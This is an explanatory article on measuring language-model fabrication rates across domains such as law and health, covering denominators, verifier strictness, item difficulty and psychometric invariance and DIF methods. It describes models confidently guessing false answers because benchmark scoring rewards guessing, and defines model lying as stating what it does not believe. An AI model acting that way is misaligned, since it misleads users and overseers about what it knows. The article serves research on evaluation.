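# Testing whether hallucination and honesty measures work the same way across knowledge domains

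## What a fabrication rate measures and why it can differ between domains

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination or a fabrication. They measure how often this happens with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with reference answers that they put to many models under the same conditions. Some benchmarks sort their questions by domain, or field of knowledge, such as law, health or software, and their makers publish a separate fabrication rate for each. These rates usually differ, and the difference between two of them is a domain gap.

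A model may have a higher fabrication rate in law than in medicine because it makes things up more readily about law. But the law questions could also have been harder, or the people who built the benchmark may have checked or counted the answers in a way that produces a gap on its own.

### Fabrication, honesty and abstention

A fabrication is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or lacks support in the source or body of knowledge used to check it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The model could have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that it did not know.

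The words "presents as fact" matter because many researchers do not separate confident errors from admissions of doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of those papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

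The definition also leaves open what to check a statement against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it true. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test relies on a "reference world" that determines what is true, and that benchmark designers should say which one they have chosen.

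Papers differ widely in what they check a model's output against to decide whether it has hallucinated. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's training data and the input text. A model trained on data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date, but by this definition it has not hallucinated. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) relies on a human expert's judgment and also counts unverified claims, including those without a source, so even a correct statement about voter registration can be a hallucination. Rates for two domains are not on the same scale if the outputs were checked against different references.

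Honesty is a separate property, the agreement between what a model states and what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statement, its belief and the truth. A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it is lying if its statement differs from its belief and it means the listener to accept the statement. A model that states a wrong date it believes to be right is therefore honest but mistaken. Measuring honesty requires a different kind of test from an ordinary benchmark, which compares only the statement with the truth and so cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

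### From a question to a number

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions, or items, in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics combined. An automated question writer built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the items from authoritative publications, reworded ambiguous ones and removed those it could not fix.

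The model under test then receives each item without search or other tools, along with an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and it either answers or abstains. A verifier then decides whether the answer is true. The verifier can be a person, a program or a database lookup, but here it is another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compares the answer with the reference and assigns one of four grades. For example, one item asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the item counts as not attempted. The last step is to add up the grades.

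An item is only one wording of a question, so a wrong answer to it does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues rephrased questions that models had answered wrongly, without adding hints. The models then answered some of them correctly but still got others wrong in every version tried.

A long answer, such as a biography or a legal memo, contains many statements, so researchers must also decide what to count. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error. Other researchers split the response into separate claims and check each one. If every memo in a set contains ten claims and one of them is false, the fabrication rate is 100% by the first method and 10% by the second. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that when researchers count claims, the total is determined by their rules for splitting a text and for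 dropping claims that nobody can verify.

### Three denominators

Short answers avoid that problem, but there are at least three reasonable ways to turn the wrong ones into a rate. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in each of two domains. In domain A, it gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. In domain B, it gets 70 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 15.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Domain A | Domain B |
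|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 15/100 = 15% |
| questions attempted | 30/70 = 43% | 15/85 = 18% |
| questions not answered correctly | 30/60 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |

Every row uses the same answers. The model's fabrication rate is twice as high in domain A when calculated over all questions, but the domains have the same rate when it is calculated over only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

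Researchers use all three measures, sometimes under the same name. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers over all questions. It separately reports wrong answers as a share of attempts, with a warning to read that figure together with coverage, the proportion of questions the model attempted. Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the measure in the bottom row of the table, i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the partially correct ones and a the abstentions. Their headline score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by all questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Domain A would score 10 and domain B 55, so the same benchmark would show a wide gap between the domains on the index and none on the hallucination rate.

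No single denominator is correct, because each gives a rate that measures something different. The share of all questions that receive a false answer measures how often someone who asks will be given one. The share of attempts measures how often the model's answers are false. The share of questions not answered correctly comes closest to describing the model's behaviour, because it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it doesn't give the right one.

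The fabrication rate can still understate a model's willingness to guess, because a lucky guess counts as correct and drops out of the calculation. Suppose a model does not know the answers to 60 questions, guesses on 30 and abstains on 30. If every guess is wrong, the rate is 30/60, or 50%. If the questions are yes-or-no and half the guesses are right, the rate is 15/45, or 33%, even though the model was just as willing to guess.

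The choice of denominator can also reverse the ranking of two domains. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in each. In the first domain, where it knows little, it gets 10 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 60. In the second, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Wrong answers make up 30% of all questions in both domains. As a share of attempted questions, they are 75% in the first domain and 33% in the second. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they are 33% in the first and 75% in the second.

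Published comparisons between models show differences of this size. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it gave a wrong answer to 99% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more.

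### Why models guess

The best-known explanation for the guessing comes from Kalai and colleagues, who compare models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer and a blank both earn zero, a student should guess rather than leave a blank. Most benchmarks use this scoring. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers choose and tune models by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

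They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example that a wrong answer loses three points, so that guessing improves the expected score only above 75% confidence. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When they stated the scoring rule in the questions, the same method raised the score, though they had to adapt it where the rule gave no credit for abstaining.

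The explanation covers guessing in general and does not by itself explain why a model would guess more about law than about health. If a model never abstains, every answer it gives is either right or wrong, so its fabrication rate over all questions is 100% minus its accuracy. For such a model, any gap in fabrication rate between domains reflects an equal gap in accuracy.

### Four sources of a domain gap

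A difference in fabrication rates between domains can come from the model's behaviour, the difficulty of the items, errors by the verifier or the rule for counting fabrications. Usually more than one of these contributes.

Most readers take a difference in fabrication rate between two domains to be a difference in the model's behaviour. On this reading, the model is equally ignorant in both domains but more willing to invent an answer in one, perhaps because its training rewarded a confident manner there.

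Difficult questions can raise a measured hallucination rate just as a tendency to fabricate can. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark on which models show high hallucination rates, notes that the cause could be fabrication or the difficulty of stating niche knowledge precisely. Jackson and colleagues tried their items on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough overall, but this doesn't establish that the law items are as hard as the health items. They also let law questions refer to particular sections and provisions, while in most other domains they removed questions that depended on the details of one text.

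There is a theoretical reason to expect such differences. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for an idealised model that has completed only its first stage of training, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A domain with more one-off details would therefore have a higher minimum error rate. Rarity is not the only factor, however. The 2026 paper notes that models have been notorious for inventing book and article references, even though real references tend to appear in many places.

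A verifier can produce a gap between domains by making more mistakes in one than in the other. If it wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers in domain B, a count of 70 right and 15 wrong out of 100 questions becomes 63 right and 22 wrong, and the measured share of questions answered wrongly rises from 15% to 22%. The reference answers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that dataset's inherent error rate at about 3%.

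A verifier that follows its instructions perfectly may still be stricter in some fields than in others, which can skew comparisons between them. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience accept "100.2 million" when the reference is "100 million", but they require section and version numbers to match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software library. Section numbers come up in law and version numbers in software, while amounts of money are more common in business.

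The counting rule is the easiest source of difference to handle, because anyone with the counts of right, wrong, partial and abstained answers can recompute the rate. The other three sources are harder to separate. Psychometricians face a similar problem with exams taken by different groups of people, and their tests for differential item functioning and measurement invariance partly apply here.

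### Choosing a model and training one

Norman and colleagues mention lawyers whom a court disciplined in 2025 because their filings, written with the help of a language model, cited cases that did not exist. A law firm or hospital that wants to avoid this has two different decisions to make. One is which model to use. Jackson and colleagues advise choosing by domain, since different models led in different domains, and that advice largely survives the problems above: within one domain every model faces the same items and the same verifier. (Not entirely. They concede that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models of the GPT-5 family.)

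The other decision is how far to trust the chosen model in each field, for instance whether a person must check its legal answers but not its medical ones. This depends on comparing domains, and the reason for the gap between them matters a great deal. If the law items were unusually obscure, the model may do much better on the firm's routine questions than the benchmark suggests. If the model guesses whenever it lacks a legal answer, routine questions are at risk as well. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with a made-up acronym and a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, so the domain with the lower rate may still need more checking.

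A developer who wants a model to fabricate less has to address each source differently. If the model is guessing, the developer can train it to abstain. If it lacks knowledge, more data or a search tool can help, though it is worth rephrasing the questions first. Of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tested whether another wording would fix the error. If the verifier is faulty, the developer needs to repair it. A developer who mistakes the verifier's errors for guessing may train the model to abstain on questions it already answers correctly.

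## The theory of measurement invariance and differential item functioning

To separate what a model knows from how hard its questions are, researchers need a formula that includes both. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of knowledge, attitudes and personality, developed such formulas for human exams. They also worked out when scores from two groups are comparable and how to find questions that bias the comparison. This theory doesn't fit domains well, because it mostly compares groups of test-takers and a domain is a group of questions.

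### From answers to traits

Item response theory (IRT) starts from the idea that each test-taker has some level of an unobserved property, the latent trait, and that each item has properties of its own. On a knowledge test the trait is knowledge, and its usual symbol is θ. The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. It gives each item a single property, its difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

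P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When the trait θ equals the difficulty b, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when the trait is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The unit is called a logit because θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

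The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination (a) is the steepness of the curve. A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if a is 2 but only 62% if a is 0.5, so an item with higher discrimination separates strong from weak test-takers more sharply.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted this formula to the responses of 1,000 open-weights models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The models' traits ran from about −2 to 3 and the items' difficulties from −5 to 7. They also split the models at random into two halves and estimated the difficulties separately in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992, so with that many models, chance has little effect on the ordering of items by difficulty.

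The formulas work for any outcome with two values, not only right and wrong answers. If researchers score a response 1 when the model fabricates and 0 when it does not, θ becomes the model's tendency to fabricate and b becomes the item's resistance to fabrication. One trait is probably not enough when models can abstain, because a model that lacks an answer may either guess or decline.

### What two groups must share

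William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait (also written θ), g for the group and F for the probability distribution. Under this definition, once the trait level is known, the group gives no further information about the answers. The groups can still differ in the trait itself. For example, doctors may outscore lawyers on an invariant anatomy test, as long as a doctor and a lawyer with equal knowledge of anatomy are equally likely to answer each item correctly.

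Few tests meet this condition in full, so psychometricians also use weaker versions, which they usually state with the formula of factor analysis:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

The intercept α_i is the expected answer to item i at a trait level of zero. The loading λ_i is how much the answer rises per unit of the trait, and ε_i is noise. Loadings correspond to discrimination in IRT, and intercepts correspond roughly to difficulty with the sign reversed, since easier items have higher intercepts. The weaker versions of invariance form a hierarchy in which each level includes the conditions of the levels below it.

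| Rung | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items go with which traits | the structure of the test, but no scores |
| Metric | also the loadings | differences between members of a group, and how the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | the groups' average trait levels |
| Strict | also the variance of the noise | the spread of raw scores as well as their averages |

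Thermometers roughly illustrate the two middle levels, metric and scalar invariance. Celsius and Kelvin thermometers have the same unit, so a rise of five degrees is the same on both, but their zeros differ, so their readings can't be compared directly. Groups with equal loadings (metric invariance) share a unit, but they also need equal intercepts (scalar invariance) to share a zero.

The algebra is short. Suppose the loading of an item is the same in groups A and B, and write κ for a group's average trait level. The difference between the groups' average answers is then

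(α_A − α_B) + λ(κ_A − κ_B).

If the intercepts are equal, the first bracket is zero and the gap between domain averages reflects only a real difference in the trait. Otherwise, the gap combines the difference in intercepts with any difference in the trait. Equal loadings are therefore not enough to show that domains differ in the trait.

A test can fail at even the lowest level of invariance, which requires only that the items group together in the same way in each population. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a personality questionnaire whose items form five clusters in human answers, one for each trait. The models' answers did not form these clusters in any of the set-ups tried, including one in which each model played a range of characters. On another questionnaire, the models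 tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. The models' extraversion scores mean little, whether high or low, because the items do not group together as they do in people.

### A survey with domains as its groups

Most studies of invariance compare countries, sexes or languages, but *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) compares domains in which people might use AI. Although it surveys people's opinions, not the behaviour of models, it shows how to test successively stricter levels of invariance across domains.

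The researchers randomly assigned 891 members of a German online panel to one of three domains: loans, hiring or medical treatment. Each person rated twelve uses of AI from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening), with three items for each of four functions (recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making). The items were templates filled in according to the domain. For example, one item concerned AI that would "recommend" granting credit, hiring an applicant or treating a patient.

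Kieslich and colleagues first fitted the same four-trait structure in all three domains. A strict test of fit rejected it (p < .001), but such tests reject easily in large samples, and the researchers accepted the structure because other indices of fit were good. They then required the loadings to be equal across domains, and the resulting loss of fit was just short of significant (p = .052). Requiring equal intercepts as well made the fit significantly worse (p = .008).

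The problem seemed to come from one decision-making item, about AI that would "preset" an action. In the loan group, its average rating was 0.17 points below that of the item about AI that would "decide on" an action. In the medical group, the gap was 0.39 points. When the researchers let the intercept of "preset" vary by domain and kept the others equal, the fit was no longer significantly worse than with equal loadings alone (p = .094). Psychometricians call this partial scalar invariance. The remaining items serve as anchor items, which researchers assume work the same way in every group and use to put the groups on a common scale. Strict invariance did not hold (p < .001).

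On that basis, Kieslich and colleagues compared the averages and found medical AI generally less threatening than AI in lending or hiring. The raw ratings showed the same pattern, averaging 1.8 for AI that would detect a disease and 3.2 for AI that would detect an applicant's suitability. However, describing invariance as "accepted" overstates the evidence. The p-value of .052 was just above the usual cut-off for rejecting equal loadings, but failing to reject equality does not show that the loadings are equal. Kieslich and colleagues also used the same data to choose which intercept to release and to test the result.

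### Detecting an item that works differently

Differential item functioning (DIF) applies the same idea to one item at a time. An item shows DIF when test-takers with the same trait level but from different groups have different chances of passing it. Because DIF compares test-takers with the same trait level, Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish it from impact, an ordinary difference in how well two groups do.

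Suppose strong models have a 70% chance of passing an item and weak models a 30% chance, whichever developer made them. If 80% of developer A's models are strong and only 20% of developer B's are, A's models will pass the item 62% of the time and B's 38%. The item is fair, but the pass rates differ by 24 points because A has a larger share of strong models. To find DIF, researchers therefore have to compare models of equal ability.

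The best-known way to do this is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses it as a tool for studying item bias. Researchers sort test-takers into strata, usually by total score, and count each group's right and wrong answers to one item in each stratum. In the invented example below, the groups are two model families (sets of models that share a developer or a base model), with 50 models from each family in each stratum.

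| Stratum | Family A right / wrong | Family B right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 | (20 × 40)/(30 × 10) = 2.67 |
| High ability | 40 / 10 | 30 / 20 | (40 × 20)/(10 × 30) = 2.67 |

The odds of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong, and the odds ratio compares the families' odds. To combine the strata, researchers divide each product by the number of test-takers in its stratum, here 100, and add up the tops and bottoms separately:

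(8 + 8)/(3 + 3) = 2.67.

This is the common odds ratio. Among models of similar ability, the odds of a right answer are 2.67 times as high for family A as for family B. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American developer of standardised exams, converts the ratio to its "delta" scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −2.3 here. With A as the reference group and B as the focal group (the group of concern), a negative value means that the item is harder for B models than for A models of similar ability.

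ETS sorts such values into three categories, which the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) also uses for a national school assessment. According to NCES's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, an item belongs in category A, no DIF, if its value is below 1.0 in size or does not differ significantly from zero. Category C, strong DIF, requires a value above 1.5 in size that is also significantly greater than 1.0. All other items belong in category B, weak DIF. The invented item belongs in category C. Its value of 2.3 is well above 1.5, and it passes the significance test more narrowly. With a standard error of about 0.76 on the delta scale, the value lies 1.72 standard errors beyond 1.0, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64.

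With half as many models in every cell, the odds ratio would still be 2.67, but the item would fall to category B. The categories depend on both the size of an effect and its statistical certainty, so an item may miss category C only because it had too few test-takers. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that even with large samples, the rule for category C often detects few of the items with DIF.

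Logistic regression does the same job without sorting test-takers into strata. For each item, the analyst predicts the log-odds of a right answer as

β0 + β1 × ability + β2 × group + β3 × ability × group,

and checks whether the group terms improve the prediction. If β2 differs from zero and β3 does not, one group has the same advantage at every ability level, which is uniform DIF. In the invented example, with the group variable set to 1 for family A and 0 for family B, β2 is the logarithm of 2.67, or 0.98, and β3 is zero because the odds ratio is the same in both strata.

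If β3 differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability, which is called non-uniform DIF. Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* uses IRT curves to contrast this with uniform DIF. If two groups have the same discrimination of 1.2 but difficulties of 0 and 0.8, their curves never cross, and the odds ratio is 2.6 at every trait level. If both groups instead have a difficulty of 0 but discriminations of 1.5 and 0.6, their chances of answering correctly are 95% and 77% at a trait level of 2, but 5% and 23% at −2, so the first group has the advantage at high ability and the second at low ability. A Mantel–Haenszel analysis that pools strong and weak test-takers may miss this difference because the opposite effects cancel out.

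Briggs also applies the methods to a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On item 26, 36% of the males and 30% of the females answered correctly, but after matching on total score the odds ratio was 1.10 and not significant, so the gap was mostly impact. On item 20 the figures were 28% and 16%, and the odds ratio after matching was 1.86, or −1.45 on the delta scale. Logistic regression gave a consistent result for item 20. The group term was highly significant, and the term for an advantage that changes with total score was not (p = .96). Of the 31 items, 28 fell into category A, three into B and none into C.

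The third approach is to estimate each item's IRT curve in both groups and compare the curves. This avoids a weakness of total scores, which weigh every item equally even when some discriminate much better than others. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) examines when this approach agrees with the Mantel–Haenszel approach. Holland and Thayer had shown that the two are compatible under the one-parameter model, where all items discriminate equally. Under that model, given a suitable matching score, an item with the same curve in both groups satisfies the Mantel–Haenszel hypothesis of no DIF.

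If an analyst fits the formula separately to two groups, the software usually sets the average trait in each group to zero, so the two groups' curves can't be compared directly. If one group is actually half a logit stronger, every item appears half a logit harder for the weaker group, even if no item has DIF. Anchor items fix this by putting both groups on the same scale.

The analyst still has to decide which items can serve as anchors. One common program, lordif, starts by assuming that no item has DIF and estimating each test-taker's trait. It flags items with the logistic regression tests, gives the flagged items separate curves for each group, and re-estimates the traits with the rest as anchors. It repeats this cycle until it flags the same items twice in a row. In a 2012 review, Zwick found that cleaning the matching score this way raises detection rates when most DIF runs in one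 direction but can lower them when DIF is balanced. She still advises doing it when the likely pattern is unknown.

A flagged item is not necessarily faulty, so someone has to read it to decide. If family B does badly on a question about an appeal court because its training data contained few of that court's judgments, its low score may reflect a real gap in its knowledge of law.

If every item on the test is unfair to the same group, the total score is unfair too, and cleaning it does not help. As Briggs explains, matching on that score cannot distinguish bias from a real difference in ability. DIF analysis therefore works only if at least some of the items are fair.

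### Why responses alone cannot explain a domain gap

Researchers can compare two model families by giving both the same law questions and looking for items with unusual results. Two domains, such as law and health, have no questions in common. If the whole set of law questions is unusually hard, no law item stands out from the rest.

The one-parameter formula shows the consequence. Let θ_md be the trait of model m in domain d, so that a model can know more about health than about law, and let b_i be the difficulty of an item i in that domain. The chance of a right answer is

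P = σ(θ_md − b_i).

Now pick any number c, and add it to the trait of every model in the domain and to the difficulty of every item in it:

σ((θ_md + c) − (b_i + c)) = σ(θ_md − b_i).

Adding the same number to every trait and every difficulty in a domain changes none of the predicted probabilities, because the number cancels. The model fits the responses equally well either way, so statisticians say that the domain's overall level is not identified.

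For example, suppose that one model answers 73% of the health questions and 38% of the law questions correctly, and a second model answers 62% and 18%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all questions within a domain are equally hard, and set the health difficulty to 0. The models' health traits are then 1.0 and 0.5. Two accounts fit the law results equally well.

| Account of the law results | Trait of model 1 in law | Trait of model 2 in law | Difficulty of law items | Predicted right answers |
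|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models know less law | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 38% and 18% |
| The law questions are harder | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 38% and 18% |

The rows differ by a constant of 1.5. In the bottom row, model 1's knowledge of law is as good as its knowledge of health, and its poor law score is due entirely to the questions. Any mixture of the two accounts would fit equally well.

More data cannot show which account is correct. A benchmark with a million law questions and ten thousand models would estimate the percentages almost perfectly, but both accounts would still fit them. The correlation of 0.992 that Paquin and Jain found between their two sets of difficulties is good evidence that the estimates are stable, but it cannot distinguish the accounts either, because a constant added to the difficulty of every item in a subject would have raised both sets equally.

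Software nevertheless returns a definite number for each domain, because the analyst has to choose a zero point for the scale. Setting the average trait to zero in every domain makes the whole gap between domains appear as a difference in item difficulty, while setting the average difficulty to zero makes the same gap appear as a difference in the models' traits between domains. Giving each model a single trait value for all domains also attributes any gap the models share to item difficulty. A result such as "the law items were harder by 1.5 logits" may therefore reflect a choice made before the analysis began.

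Comparisons between models survive. In both rows, model 1 is 1.0 logit ahead of model 2 in law, because the constant cancels when one trait is subtracted from the other. In health it is 0.5 ahead. Model 2 thus falls half a logit further behind in moving from health to law, whichever account is true. A benchmark can show that one model has a special weakness in law relative to another. It cannot show from the responses alone that models in general do. (This half logit is a form of DIF: with the health questions as anchors, the law questions come out harder for model 2.)

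Even this result depends on the one-parameter formula, which fixes the discrimination of every item at 1 and so gives all domains the same unit. Under the two-parameter formula, an analyst can also double every trait and every difficulty in one domain and halve its discriminations without changing any prediction. This rescaling preserves the order of the models within each domain and the relative distances between them. But an analyst who says that a lead of 1.0 in law is larger than a lead of 0.5 in health has to assume that the two domains share a unit, as metric invariance requires of groups.

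The verifier creates the same problem. If it grades every law answer somewhat more strictly than health answers, every law item looks harder, and the responses don't show that the grading is the reason. Unlike a question's difficulty, the verifier's strictness can be checked directly by having people regrade a sample of its decisions.

The survey of AI threats has the same problem, although its researchers compared domain averages. Their test of intercepts could show that "preset" had shifted relative to the other decision-making items. But if all three items had sounded milder for medical treatment than for loans, in proportion to their loadings, the data would have looked exactly as if people felt less threatened. The comparison is reasonable because the items were worded identically apart from the domain, but this justification rests on the wording rather than on the test result. A question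 about a statute of limitations and one about a drug dose don't share even a template, so the same argument can't be made for them.

To separate the accounts, researchers need more than the responses, such as items that belong to both domains or a justified assumption that certain questions are equally hard. How well these links work depends on the benchmark's design.

### Testing across models and testing across questions

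"Is this benchmark invariant across domains?" can mean two things. A respondent-side test divides the test-takers into groups, such as model families, and checks whether each item works the same way for all of them. DIF analysis is a respondent-side test, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. An item-side test keeps the same models but divides the questions by domain, and checks whether the same rule predicts difficulty in each one.

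Paquin and Jain's main test was item-side. They described each MMLU question by nine measurable properties of its text, such as the complexity of its sentences and the share of its words that name people, places or other entities. They then predicted difficulty from these properties:

b_i = β0 + β1 X_1i + ... + β9 X_9i + ε_i,

where X_1i to X_9i are the nine properties of item i. They fitted the equation separately to the science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions and to all the others. If the same rule held in both sets, each property would have the same slope in both. The clearest exception was the share of named entities. Questions with more of them were harder in the scientific subjects, and there was no such relationship elsewhere.

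Paquin and Jain left the intercept β0 out of the comparison because a difference there would reflect a shift in baseline difficulty, not a difference in the rule. Another reason to leave it out is that adding the cancelling constant c to every difficulty in a domain adds c to β0 but doesn't change any of the nine slopes. An item-side test can therefore show that different things make questions hard in law and in health, but not that law is harder.

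They also warn that their item-side result does not rule out comparing models on a single trait. The two kinds of test can disagree. Every item could work the same way for all model families even if obscure names made law questions harder but had no effect in health. Conversely, some law items could favour a particular family even if one rule predicted average difficulty in both domains.

A buyer who wants the best model for legal work should care mostly about the respondent side, meaning invariance between models. If several law questions favor one model family for reasons unrelated to legal knowledge, the ranking within law is skewed. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions in MMLU, so a developer can noticeably raise a model's overall average by training it further on law. They find it absurd to call this a gain in general intelligence, and conclude that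 nobody should assume invariance between models that developers have tuned on different data.

Model families also differ from groups of students because many models are slightly altered copies of others. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include 869 distinct versions and only 50 combinations of base family and size. The significance test in the Mantel–Haenszel example treated the 50 models in each cell as independent. If most of them were variants of three or four originals, the true uncertainty would be much larger, and the item would no longer qualify for category C. Sühr and colleagues point out a more basic problem, that there is still no agreed population of language models to sample from. However, researchers can do things to a model that they can't do to a student, such as controlling what it learns before the test or asking it the same question in several forms.

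### How much invariance to demand

Some social scientists think the demand for invariance has gone too far. The dispute is mostly about surveys that compare values across countries, where researchers who test for scalar invariance often don't find it. The critics object to treating that result as proof that a comparison is invalid.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that a main source of the failures is arithmetic. Survey scales have a lowest and a highest answer, so when two countries have very different averages, the answers in one of them are likely to be crowded near an end of the scale. Those answers have less room to vary, which alters the correlations between items even if everybody understands the questions in the same way. For example, if half the respondents say yes to a yes-or-no item, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but if 95% do, it is 0.95 ×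 0.05, or about 0.05. A method that looks for equal patterns of association may therefore report a difference in meaning when only the averages differ.

Their other objection is about what makes a measure good. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to a blogger, the political scientist Christian Welzel complains that scholars throw out measures whose items fail to cohere, even when the measures have strong "external linkages", meaning that they relate as expected to other things in the world. He thinks these linkages are the better criterion.

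One of the replies to Welzel and colleagues in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, by Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, concerns the difference between reflective and formative measures. In a reflective measure, the trait causes the answers, as a fever raises the reading on several thermometers, so the items should move together. In a formative measure, the items make up the score, as the prices of bread and rent make up a cost-of-living index, so they need not move together. Welzel and colleagues treat the measurement of values as formative, which would make coherence between items irrelevant. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical argument for this and ignore that formative measures are harder to validate.

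The critics held to their position in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, which offers a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that non-invariance is an artefact of groups having different averages on scales with fixed ends. The rejoinder criticises multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, the standard way of testing for invariance and the method used for the survey of AI threats.

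The arithmetic objection has less force for right-or-wrong benchmark questions than for opinion surveys, because the curves of IRT flatten towards 0% and 100%, whereas the straight line of factor analysis ignores the ends of the scale. Extreme scores are still a problem, since a domain in which nearly every model is right provides little information about how sharply its items discriminate. Even if the critics are right that failed tests prove less than people think, that does not make a gap between domains interpretable, because the cancelling constant is present even when every item works as intended.

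Whether a fabrication rate is reflective or formative depends on its use. A hospital that wants to know how many false statements its staff will see can treat the rate as a formative index, provided that the questions resemble the ones its staff ask. It need not assume that a single tendency causes all the errors. A developer who concludes that a model is "more prone to fabricate in law" is making a reflective claim and needs evidence that such a tendency exists. For either use, under Welzel's criterion, the gap between domains would be informative even without invariance if the domains with higher benchmark rates also had more fabrications in actual legal and medical work. Testing this would require checking real answers in both fields to the same standard.

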